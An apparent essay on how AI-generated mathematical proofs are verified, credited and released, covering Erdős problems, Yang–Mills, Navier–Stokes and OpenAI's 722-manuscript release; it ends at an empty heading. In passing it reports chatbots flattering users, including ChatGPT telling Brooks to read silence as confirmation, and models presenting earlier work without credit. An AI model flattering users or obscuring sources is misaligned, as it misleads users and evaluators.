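Some commenters on the guide thought its account of science was too narrow, because researchers also do useful work by observing, fitting patterns to data, building instruments or finding a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse to skip testing. The guide does exempt pure mathematics from the experiment, so an amateur mathematician has only the first step and the search to complete before contacting an expert.

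Another objection is that a claim can be correct and new but interest no one. A commenter who reviews conference papers wrote that this happens often and that the review form has a box for it. It may therefore help to ask which field considers the problem worth solving and who works on it. Eggsyntax considered importance too subjective for a short guide, but anyone who is sent the claim will certainly think about it.

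The first step can also fail. One commenter tried the prompt on a deliberately cranky essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used from a fresh account, praised the essay. GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's opinion. Eggsyntax had found Gemini too flattering even with the prompt and planned to stop recommending Gemini. The tests were informal and the models are now old, but the results suggest that criticism from a fresh model deserves more weight than praise, especially if it names an error that the person can check.

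Experts often don't answer, and according to the guide, they are receiving an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs. Their silence is almost no evidence of whether an idea is right. ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to treat silence as confirmation, and a discouraged amateur with a sound idea could as easily treat it as rejection.

One commenter doubted that the people the guide hopes to spare exist. The commenter argued that a language model helps with hard work only when the user could have done it without help, and that anyone that skilled would notice a made-up theory. Eggsyntax replied that this was too strong. Seven months later, Price produced a clear counterexample.

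### An amateur whose proof was right

Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics. On 13 April 2026 he gave GPT-5.4 Pro problem 1196 from Thomas Bloom's Erdős website, without knowing the problem's history. The model produced a proof in about 80 minutes from a single prompt.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each set has a score, the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over its members. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is large, the score can't go much above 1. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University, who had worked on such problems for years, had lowered the proven upper limit to about 1.399.

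In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) later restated the model's idea as a random walk. The walk starts at a number *n* and divides it by a prime, or a power of a prime, that leaves no remainder. If the divisor *q* is a power of the prime *p*, the walk chooses it with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, the walk divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 3 with 44% and by 4 with 28%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, because the logs of a number's prime factors, counting repeats, add up to the log of the number.

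Every number on the walk divides the one before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. A matching walk upwards from 1 also meets at most one member of a primitive set, and it can be set up to pass through each large *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*). The probabilities of meeting the set's members therefore can't add up to more than 1. The score is almost the same sum, so it can't be much more than 1 either.

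Price thought the proof looked right but couldn't verify it. He sent it to Barreto, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that, according to Tao, everyone who had tried the problem before had begun with the same standard moves, while the model took a different route. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. The experts recognised the idea despite the writing, which fits what First Proof's referees found.

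Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that Barreto also had the proof formalised in Lean with software from Math, Inc. By 4 May eight people, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, had posted a paper that used the method to settle several other conjectures. Its human authors had reviewed and rewritten the proofs.

The model's reasoning would have been little help in recognising the discovery. A commenter on the problem's forum page (Bloom, *Erdős Problem #1196*) read the published summary of the reasoning trace and reported that the von Mangoldt function, which supplies the walk's probabilities, never appears in it.

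Price's situation differed from Brooks's in ways that had little to do with talent. Someone else had stated the question precisely decades earlier, so the model couldn't adjust it to suit the answer. Price used one prompt, so praise couldn't build up over a long conversation. Anyone could see which result the proof had to beat, and Barreto could read enough of the proof to judge whether experts should look at it. Brooks had only the chatbot's account of what his theory was and what it could do.

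### How recipients sort the claims

Bloom says that people without the background to verify AI output increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages after asking an AI to write the proof, check it and write the paper. He told Quanta Magazine that no human has read these papers or is going to read them.

*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a site that collects models' attempts at Erdős problems, labels each attempt. One label is "incorrect", but even a correct proof can be labeled "trivial", "known", or a "technicality", which means it answers the wording without solving the intended problem. The label "accepted" requires a citation showing that the solution has been verified.

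Forum moderators have less time per claim and look for signs that a person vouches for the text. LessWrong's moderators publicly list rejected posts with reasons, one of which is that the writing seems to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap". LessWrong's policy allows unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsible section if the post makes sense with that section closed. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, accepts posts that someone has worked through with a model over several drafts, but discourages posts that a model has written from a list of bullet points.

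Mathematicians usually post papers on arXiv before peer review. ArXiv's moderators screen submissions, and many new authors need an endorsement from an established author, but nobody there referees the proofs. A paper's appearance on arXiv is therefore weak evidence that the paper is correct.

Recipients have to weigh the benefit of checking a claim against the effort, and senders tend to emphasise the benefit. Brooks's messages described a threat to the world's security, but anyone can write that, so it gave the recipients no reason to believe him. One commenter on the guide advises opening with a near-threat that the reader will look foolish for ignoring the paper. The guide more convincingly advises the opposite, on the grounds that telling busy scientists at length that an idea is important makes them less likely to take it seriously.

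A sender can also make the claim easier to check. A good message should state the claim in a sentence or two, give the source of the question and the best earlier result, and describe a test the claim could have failed. It should link to the data or code and to the fresh model's assessment, including its criticisms. It should also name the model that produced the work and identify any parts the sender can't vouch for. If there is a Lean proof, an expert should have checked its formal statement.

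It also helps to write to someone who already wants the answer. Barreto and Price were the first to get a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro to a problem that mathematician Will Brian had contributed to a collection run by the research group Epoch AI. Brian and a colleague had published it as a conjecture in 2019, and he had since tried several times to prove it without success. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, he plans to write up the solution for publication, and Barreto and Price can be co-authors.

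## Who should check an important result?

Price needed help from Barreto and several specialists before anyone could rely on his proof about primitive sets. Checking an important result means asking at least whether it is correct, whether it is new and whether it matters, and one person can seldom answer all three questions.

Someone can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing the history of the subject, and a proof assistant can do most of the checking. Deciding whether the result is new requires knowledge of the literature, including papers that express the same idea in other words. The people who would use the result should judge whether it matters, and they may disagree. A result can be correct without being new or important. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems, only four answered the question Erdős meant and also seemed to be new.

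### Claims that a result is new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website had marked the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

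Correcting the claim didn't require finding a mathematical error, and a message to Bloom beforehand would have prevented the mistake. The search itself was useful, because published solutions are hard to find when authors use different terms for the same thing. Models can therefore do much of the work of checking whether a result is new, as long as someone reports the outcome accurately.

OpenAI ran into a subtler version of the problem in August 2026, when it announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The original announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2026), said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade" and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

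Specialists then read the paper, which ran to nearly 250 pages, and objected to two of its most exciting results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes both. The first improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised a central argument, which the model had presented as its own, from a paper he and a collaborator had published in 2016. The second shows that some groups (a kind of algebraic structure) are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, so there had been progress within the decade.

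Miller called the missing credit deliberate and said it pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. Anyone can confirm the missing credit by checking the earlier papers, but this doesn't show what OpenAI's staff knew. A model can reproduce an argument from its training text without identifying the source. OpenAI corrected the wording of its announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper.

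A proof assistant can't detect a failure to credit earlier work, because it accepts a valid lemma no matter who proved it first. The people whose work went uncredited are often best placed to check for this. They have an interest in the outcome, but that does little harm when the evidence is two documents that a third person can compare.

### Four candidates

The developer, the human author, journal referees and a panel of specialists could each do the checking, and each has a different weakness.

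| Checker | Competence | Independence | Capacity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High where it employs specialists | Low, because it gains from success | High | It can amend its own announcement |
| Human author | Anything from none to expert | Low | Enough for their own result | High, because their name is on the paper |
| Journal referees | High if the editor chooses well | Usually high | Scarce | Low, because they are usually anonymous |
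| Panel of specialists | High within its members' fields | Depends on who chooses the members | A few results at a time | Members sign the verdict |

The developer has to check first, because only the developer has the full record of prompts, failed attempts and raw reasoning. But its judgement isn't enough. In February's First Proof, OpenAI thought a proof was likely to be right when it was wrong, and the Anthropic researchers who checked the attack on AES weren't cryptographers. Developers also want the publicity. Michael Harris of Columbia University said the main labs are using mathematics "to attract investment so that each of them will be left standing" (Geo.tv, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026).

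Under the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), responsibility for correct arguments and complete citations "remains exclusively with the human authors", whatever tools they used, and authors who can't trace the origin of an idea should say so explicitly. A working group of 16 researchers published the declaration on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it.

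This rule makes someone responsible for every mistake, but it doesn't ensure that person has the skill to find it. Price met the declaration's standard only by sharing authorship with people who could verify his proof. The rule is harder to apply to a company's result if nobody signs the paper.

Journal referees have the independence that developers and authors lack. The declaration calls for results to still go through peer review, but notes that AI-generated arguments are putting reviewers under increasing pressure. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 files at once. First Proof's referees spent up to a day and a half on each submission. At a day and a half each, 700 manuscripts would take one person about 1,050 days, or more than four years of full-time work, and many of these papers are probably harder to read than First Proof's submissions. To reduce the load, the declaration suggests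 formal proofs where appropriate and outside review before submission.

### Nine mathematicians and the unit-distance conjecture

A panel can examine one result more thoroughly than a journal usually would. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. On a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 5² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances, which gives about 6*n* pairs. Using distances that occur in more directions gives more pairs, but the improvement grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so for any ε > 0 the number of pairs would stay below about *n*^(1 + ε).

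The model proved that some arrangements beat this limit. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had been testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems.

Nine mathematicians then wrote their own version of the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) describe it as digested, human-verified, somewhat simplified and somewhat more general. The construction takes its points from number fields, which are number systems that extend the fractions. It produces fewer unit distances as the field's root discriminant, a measure of its complexity, increases. The proof therefore uses an infinite tower of increasingly large fields in which the root discriminant stays bounded.

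According to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026), Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon gave an explicit bound, showing that some arrangements of *n* points have at least *Cn*^1.014114 unit distances, where *C* is a constant. If the number of points grows a millionfold, the guaranteed number of unit distances per point rises by a factor of only about 1.2. The best proven upper limit, about *n*^(4/3), would allow a factor of 100, so much of the problem remains open.

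Bloom's signature carries extra weight because he had publicly corrected OpenAI seven months earlier. The HAWK team's agreement was more convincing for a similar reason, since the attack broke their own scheme. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later computer check, a 14,831-line Lean proof that assumes two older theorems without proving them. Its developers compared both statements with the original sources by hand. Another team's Lean version, about 33,000 lines long, assumes the same two theorems. The code alone therefore doesn't certify the whole result, but those two theorems are the only gaps a reader has to examine.

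### Five physicists and the Yang–Mills proof

Unlike the nine, who could publish and rewrite their proof, the committee that received OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof had to check 1,147 pages that outsiders could not see. OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form the committee. He recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook, according to *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant.

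On 3 November, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean version matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. On 25 November they released everything else they held, including the 1,147 pages, and marked each item as unassessed.

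Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard part was deciding whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. At first, the formal theorem was a little too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Checking the axioms and running several kernels would not have exposed either problem.

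Peter Woit, who writes a physics blog at Columbia University, still disputes the claim. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence", a limit obtained from a compactness argument, unless other methods establish its properties. A compactness argument can show that a limit exists without identifying it. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … stays within bounds, so a theorem guarantees that part of it settles towards a limit, but the theorem doesn't determine whether that limit is 1 or −1. Physicists build a quantum theory from a series of approximations, and a limit known only to exist might be a different theory, even one in which particles don't interact.

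The committee ran stronger tests and concluded that the theory is Yang–Mills theory, which addresses part of this worry. Whether those tests are enough to satisfy the prize rules is a separate question. Jaffe wrote the official description with Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, so the committee knew the rules. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit objects that Jaffe is the only member who specialises in constructing such theories rigorously. That expertise matters a great deal for understanding the written proof, but less for recognising what a Yang–Mills theory should look like.

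Witten told Mint that the result was a "very important milestone" but was unlikely to change how physicists work, because they already trust the theory. A proof of the other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, might explain why quarks bind together.

Outsiders objected most to the secrecy. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that for a month nobody could challenge OpenAI's description of the material. That description included a "unified completion of the Standard Model", but Woit found that the theory lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. Douglas and colleagues think the faults they found justify a short, fixed delay. But they accept that the group applying such a policy shouldn't also set it, and want a professional society to host the discussion. A panel can check a proof while it is secret, but outsiders can't verify the panel's work until the proof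 is released. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof.

### The advisory group in Princeton

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in mathematics, and that the company was working with a new Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group's nine members are Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten, Ravi Vakil, Melanie Matchett Wood, Ulrike Tillmann, Nikhil Srivastava, Camillo De Lellis and François Charles. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, those members agreed with OpenAI to create an independent body instead, and invited the others.

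The Institute for Advanced Study hosts AGMAI. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the institute helps with computing, legal matters and communications, that members are unpaid, and that they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public beyond the obvious need for confidentiality. The group will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, and it publishes its recommendations.

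The advisory group's mandate is narrower than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* presents the group as guiding the "review and communication" of results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that, according to OpenAI, the group would review emerging results and help assess their significance, but would not advise on how quickly OpenAI should advance its internal mathematical research. On its own site, the group says its purpose is to advise companies on their dealings with mathematicians, including how to present and release results. It doesn't promise to check proofs, so the fact that nine famous mathematicians advised the company that released a result is not a reason to treat the result as correct.

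The group has no power over that company either. Hairer expects AI labs to spin whatever the group recommends and acknowledges that they can ignore it. AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, argues that the group's first statement opposed testing advanced problems on internal models and that OpenAI's October release has already disregarded it.

In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi asked why anyone should advise companies that could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards. Hairer had argued in the post that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain when nothing improves. That is a fair reason to give advice, but it doesn't make an advisory group a substitute for referees.

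The panels also draw on a small pool of people. Gowers and Wood belong to both the advisory group and the group of nine who rewrote the unit-distance proof, and Srivastava helped run First Proof. Harris complained in June about how often people turn to Terence Tao as though he spoke for all of mathematics. If the same few people judge every famous result, their shared blind spots will affect every verdict, and they will have little time for results that aren't famous.

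### Must anyone understand the proof?

Tao has proposed that people who publish results they obtained with AI should be able to give an expert-level talk on them. Specialists in the audience would ask about the difficult step, and a speaker who knew only a model's summary would soon be unable to answer. This test takes the listeners an hour or two, far less time than refereeing, and the author has to do most of the work beforehand.

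It would also have stopped some correct results, at least for a while. Price couldn't have given such a talk in April, and Alpöge warned that his account of Claude's parts of the Riemann proof might make no sense, but both proofs were sound.

People who think understanding is optional can point to these cases. If independent kernels accept a proof and specialists confirm the statement, other mathematicians can safely build on the theorem, even if no one can explain the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the Riemann proof on those terms, and the physicists accepted the Yang–Mills theorem, though they admitted they didn't fully understand the written argument. But someone still has to understand what the theorem states. Without the physicists' knowledge of what a Yang–Mills theory must satisfy, the weaker first version might have passed.

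Peter Scholze, whose own proof Lean users helped check, objects that mathematicians ultimately want more than true statements. In a comment on the Leiden Declaration, quoted in Woit's *End of Civilization News*, he describes the goal of research as "human understanding of mathematics". His objection is a good reason to apply Tao's test before crediting someone as an author or asking referees to read a paper, but a poor reason to reject a theorem that has passed a careful formal check.

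### Who pays and who benefits

Generating a proof has become much cheaper than judging one. First Proof's four systems cost about $9,100 to run in June, while the grading took up to 60 days of specialists' time. At $800 a day, 60 days would be worth $48,000, about five times the cost of running the systems.

The developer gets publicity and perhaps a higher valuation, while mathematicians get new theorems but also most of the unpaid work of tracing credit, simplifying arguments and connecting them to the rest of the subject. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reported that 25 leading mathematicians wrote in an open letter in September that AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive "without the willing mathematicians who must take care of their development and integration". Some checkers benefit directly. Sawin got a theorem of his own from the unit-distance proof, and Brian can publish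 the solution to a problem he had been unable to solve for years.

Developers could pay for the checking without controlling it. A company that wanted a result checked could pay a professional society, which would choose and pay the referees and publish their report whatever they concluded. The fee would also discourage companies from submitting hundreds of doubtful papers at once, much as First Proof's negative marks discouraged weak submissions. An amateur like Price couldn't afford referees at $800 a day, so the society would need to waive the fee for people without a company's backing, perhaps after someone like Barreto had read the proof and thought it worth an expert's time.

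## When should a result be published, and when reported privately?

Whoever holds a result decides whether experts can check it before the public sees it, as the Yang–Mills committee did, or only afterwards, as Stephen Miller did when he recognised his own argument in OpenAI's August paper. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, points out that mathematicians who published a proof used to announce the result, identify its contributors and demonstrate that they understood it, all at once. A company can now announce a result without identifying its contributors or demonstrating that it understands the proof.

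Publishing too early does more harm with some results than with others. A mistaken proof wastes readers' time, while the details of a working attack on a program could help criminals exploit the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

### The rumour about Navier–Stokes

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, spent about a year studying whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They extended work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed such breakdowns by hand for simpler equations. By late August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Lean had accepted the proof, but the English version their models wrote was barely readable, according to Scientific American, so they began rewriting it step by step.

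According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. They then set a new internal model, still in training, to work on every open Millennium problem. Some groups of agents tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents then found a breakdown in the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also shared each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising the proof in Lean took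 another 17 hours.

The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. Outsiders don't know what the internal model cost to run. OpenAI's executives put the computing bill in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

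According to OpenAI, its researchers heard that someone had solved the problems, but not how. That was still useful, because knowing that someone else has succeeded makes another attempt more worthwhile.

OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September, hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own results. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the papers readable. He apologised for the writing and blamed outside pressure.

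### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI began working on outside forces, a part of the problem that few people were studying, after hearing about his work with Alpöge. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout the project, though Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that it gave the agents every version of the problem. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

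Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's, but its method for the Euler equations was not. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already pioneered this approach and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Dated prompts would show when the agents began to work on outside forces, but not what the model had absorbed in training. Lean has certified the breakdown theorem, though not every lemma in OpenAI's paper. That certification doesn't help decide who deserves the credit.

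On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint letter calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. ABC Color's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) reports that the medallists object to companies using famous problems as a contest between models, but don't reject AI itself. They warn that true and false claims now arrive so quickly that people struggle to check them and connect them to earlier work, and that announcing a solution before anyone can study it invites plagiarism.

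More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He argues that mathematicians have accepted proofs too large for one person before, such as the thousands of pages classifying the finite simple groups, and that a machine's proof may also take many people to interpret. This is a good defence of publishing a proof that nobody fully understands yet, but it doesn't address the complaint about haste, because the people who classified the groups took decades and signed their papers.

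A team that finishes a proof could spend a month writing it up without losing its claim to have been first if it published a hash of its files, a short number that reveals nothing useful about the proof. First Proof's organisers did something similar when they encrypted their answers. When the team releases the files, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the files existed on the earlier date. A rival could still publish sooner, so this would work only if mathematicians agreed to honour the earlier date.

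### 722 manuscripts in one evening

In September, OpenAI announced solutions to 100 or more problems without naming the problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

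One manuscript claimed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that it would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, which puts every nontrivial zero at real part 1/2. The manuscript's claim is therefore true, but OpenAI's argument for it may still be unsound.

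OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without one might be wrong.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying what each result assumed.

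News reports disagree about who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, also credits the company. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits unnamed experts. If OpenAI's audit caught the error within a day, the company could have run the audit before the release. If outsiders caught it, that is some evidence that publishing early gets errors corrected quickly.

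OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, but that figure isn't an error rate because nobody could have read most of the others in a day. Errors in a batch like this also tend to come in groups, because one manuscript may depend on another. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions.

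Readers first had to find the papers worth checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

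Opinions of the papers varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read gave better credit to other mathematicians than earlier AI papers had. Michael Douglas, one of the physicists on the Yang–Mills committee, said the release had begun a new era.

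### How much of the advice OpenAI followed

A week before the release, AGMAI, the advisory group hosted in Princeton, published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. Its survey had asked about this case, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) summarises the requests about repositories, funding and access.

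| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Published results from an unreleased model |
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them |
| Publish at least a summary of the reasoning | Published summaries for ten results |
| Report the time and cost | Gave estimates, with an average equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
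| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted, but not a list of the failures |
| Use an independent repository | Used its own page on GitHub, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Pay for others to study the results, through outside non-profit bodies | Promised workshops and conferences, with no dates |

OpenAI said the group's advice had informed its release, and in several rows it did part of what the group wanted. It already had the prompts, so it could have published them without much extra work.

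The first request is harder to meet. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* explains the group's concern that labs with private models will get ahead of everyone else and create a two-tier profession. Delaying publication would not solve that problem and might worsen it, because the labs would know the answers before anyone else. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the group called the release the beginning, not the completion, of understanding the results.

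### Releasing early and checking first

If a company keeps a proof private, even while planning to check it, other mathematicians may go on working on a problem that someone has already solved, and a doctoral student could lose a year that way. Specialists outside the company may also be the quickest to spot an error or a missing citation, as Miller was in August, but they have to see the proof first.

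The argument for checking first is that a mistake is harder to correct after other people have started to build on it. The sign error spread to two more papers even inside OpenAI's own batch. Publicity also tends to go to the first announcement, while corrections appear later in a repository that few people will open.

As a compromise, Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have let it publish about 42% of the main results immediately, with little left for readers to check. The others could have followed as OpenAI formalised or reviewed them. Mathematicians working on those problems would have had to wait, but OpenAI could have warned them by listing the unverified results with a release date for each proof. Rival labs would also have learned from the list where to look, as OpenAI did from the September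 rumour, although that matters less to a company that promises to publish everything soon.

A Lean proof doesn't remove the need for a readable one. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard two weeks after the release. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice. The mathematicians at the meeting also want their field to build curated repositories that connect results to one another. One would have helped Buzzard, who had to look at 30 manuscripts to find seven that mattered to him.

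### What should come with a proof

Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, argues that mathematicians should describe their methods as well as their results, as experimental scientists do. He thinks anyone who uses AI agents to find a proof should say which agents they used, what data the agents were trained on, and what prompts they received and when. Other people could then learn the method, settle questions of priority and decide how much credit to give. A result from the prompt "solve problem X" might deserve different treatment from one that needed a new human idea.

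Several readers of Woit's post disagreed. One said that a computer-checked proof is more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to repeat their moment of inspiration. Another asked whether someone who finds a counterexample that everyone can verify has any duty to explain where it came from. A third said that few people could repeat a computation costing $10 million even if they had the prompts. Woit answered that his main concern was helping mathematicians understand the new tools and decide how to deal with them, rather than reproducibility.

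The objectors are right when the claim is only that a theorem is true, because people can rely on a checked proof without knowing its history. Woit is right when someone also claims that a model found the proof unaided. The proof is no evidence for that, since it would look the same if a mathematician had supplied the main idea, so anyone who makes the claim should publish separate evidence for it.

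In OpenAI's own account of Navier–Stokes, its staff chose which problems to pursue, divided the versions among the agents, supplied the Euler solution and moved ideas between groups. They may not have contributed any mathematics, but "the model was given the problem and solved it" would be a poor description. Price's result is much easier to assess because he gave one prompt to a model that anyone could buy, so other people could try the same thing.

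A complete transcript would be hard to use. The agents wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 700 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. But researchers could search the transcript, for example for the first mention of a particular technique. The prompts and a dated log of what the staff did would be far shorter, and would be enough to answer most questions about human help. None of these records would show what the model had learned in training.

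Judging what a model can do also requires knowing where it failed. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model couldn't solve. If each group of results solved one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the 4,000 it attempted. That is remarkable for open research problems, but the rate means little unless outsiders know how hard the unsolved ones were. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If a system chooses its own questions, it can pick ones it is likely to answer, so its success rate would be a weaker guide to how it would do on questions that other people care about.

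People outside mathematics also rely on the claim that a model proved a theorem on its own. Information Age notes that OpenAI reportedly hopes for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion when it goes public. An investor who buys shares because of that claim is relying on an account of how the proofs were produced, which Lean doesn't check.

### Findings that could do harm

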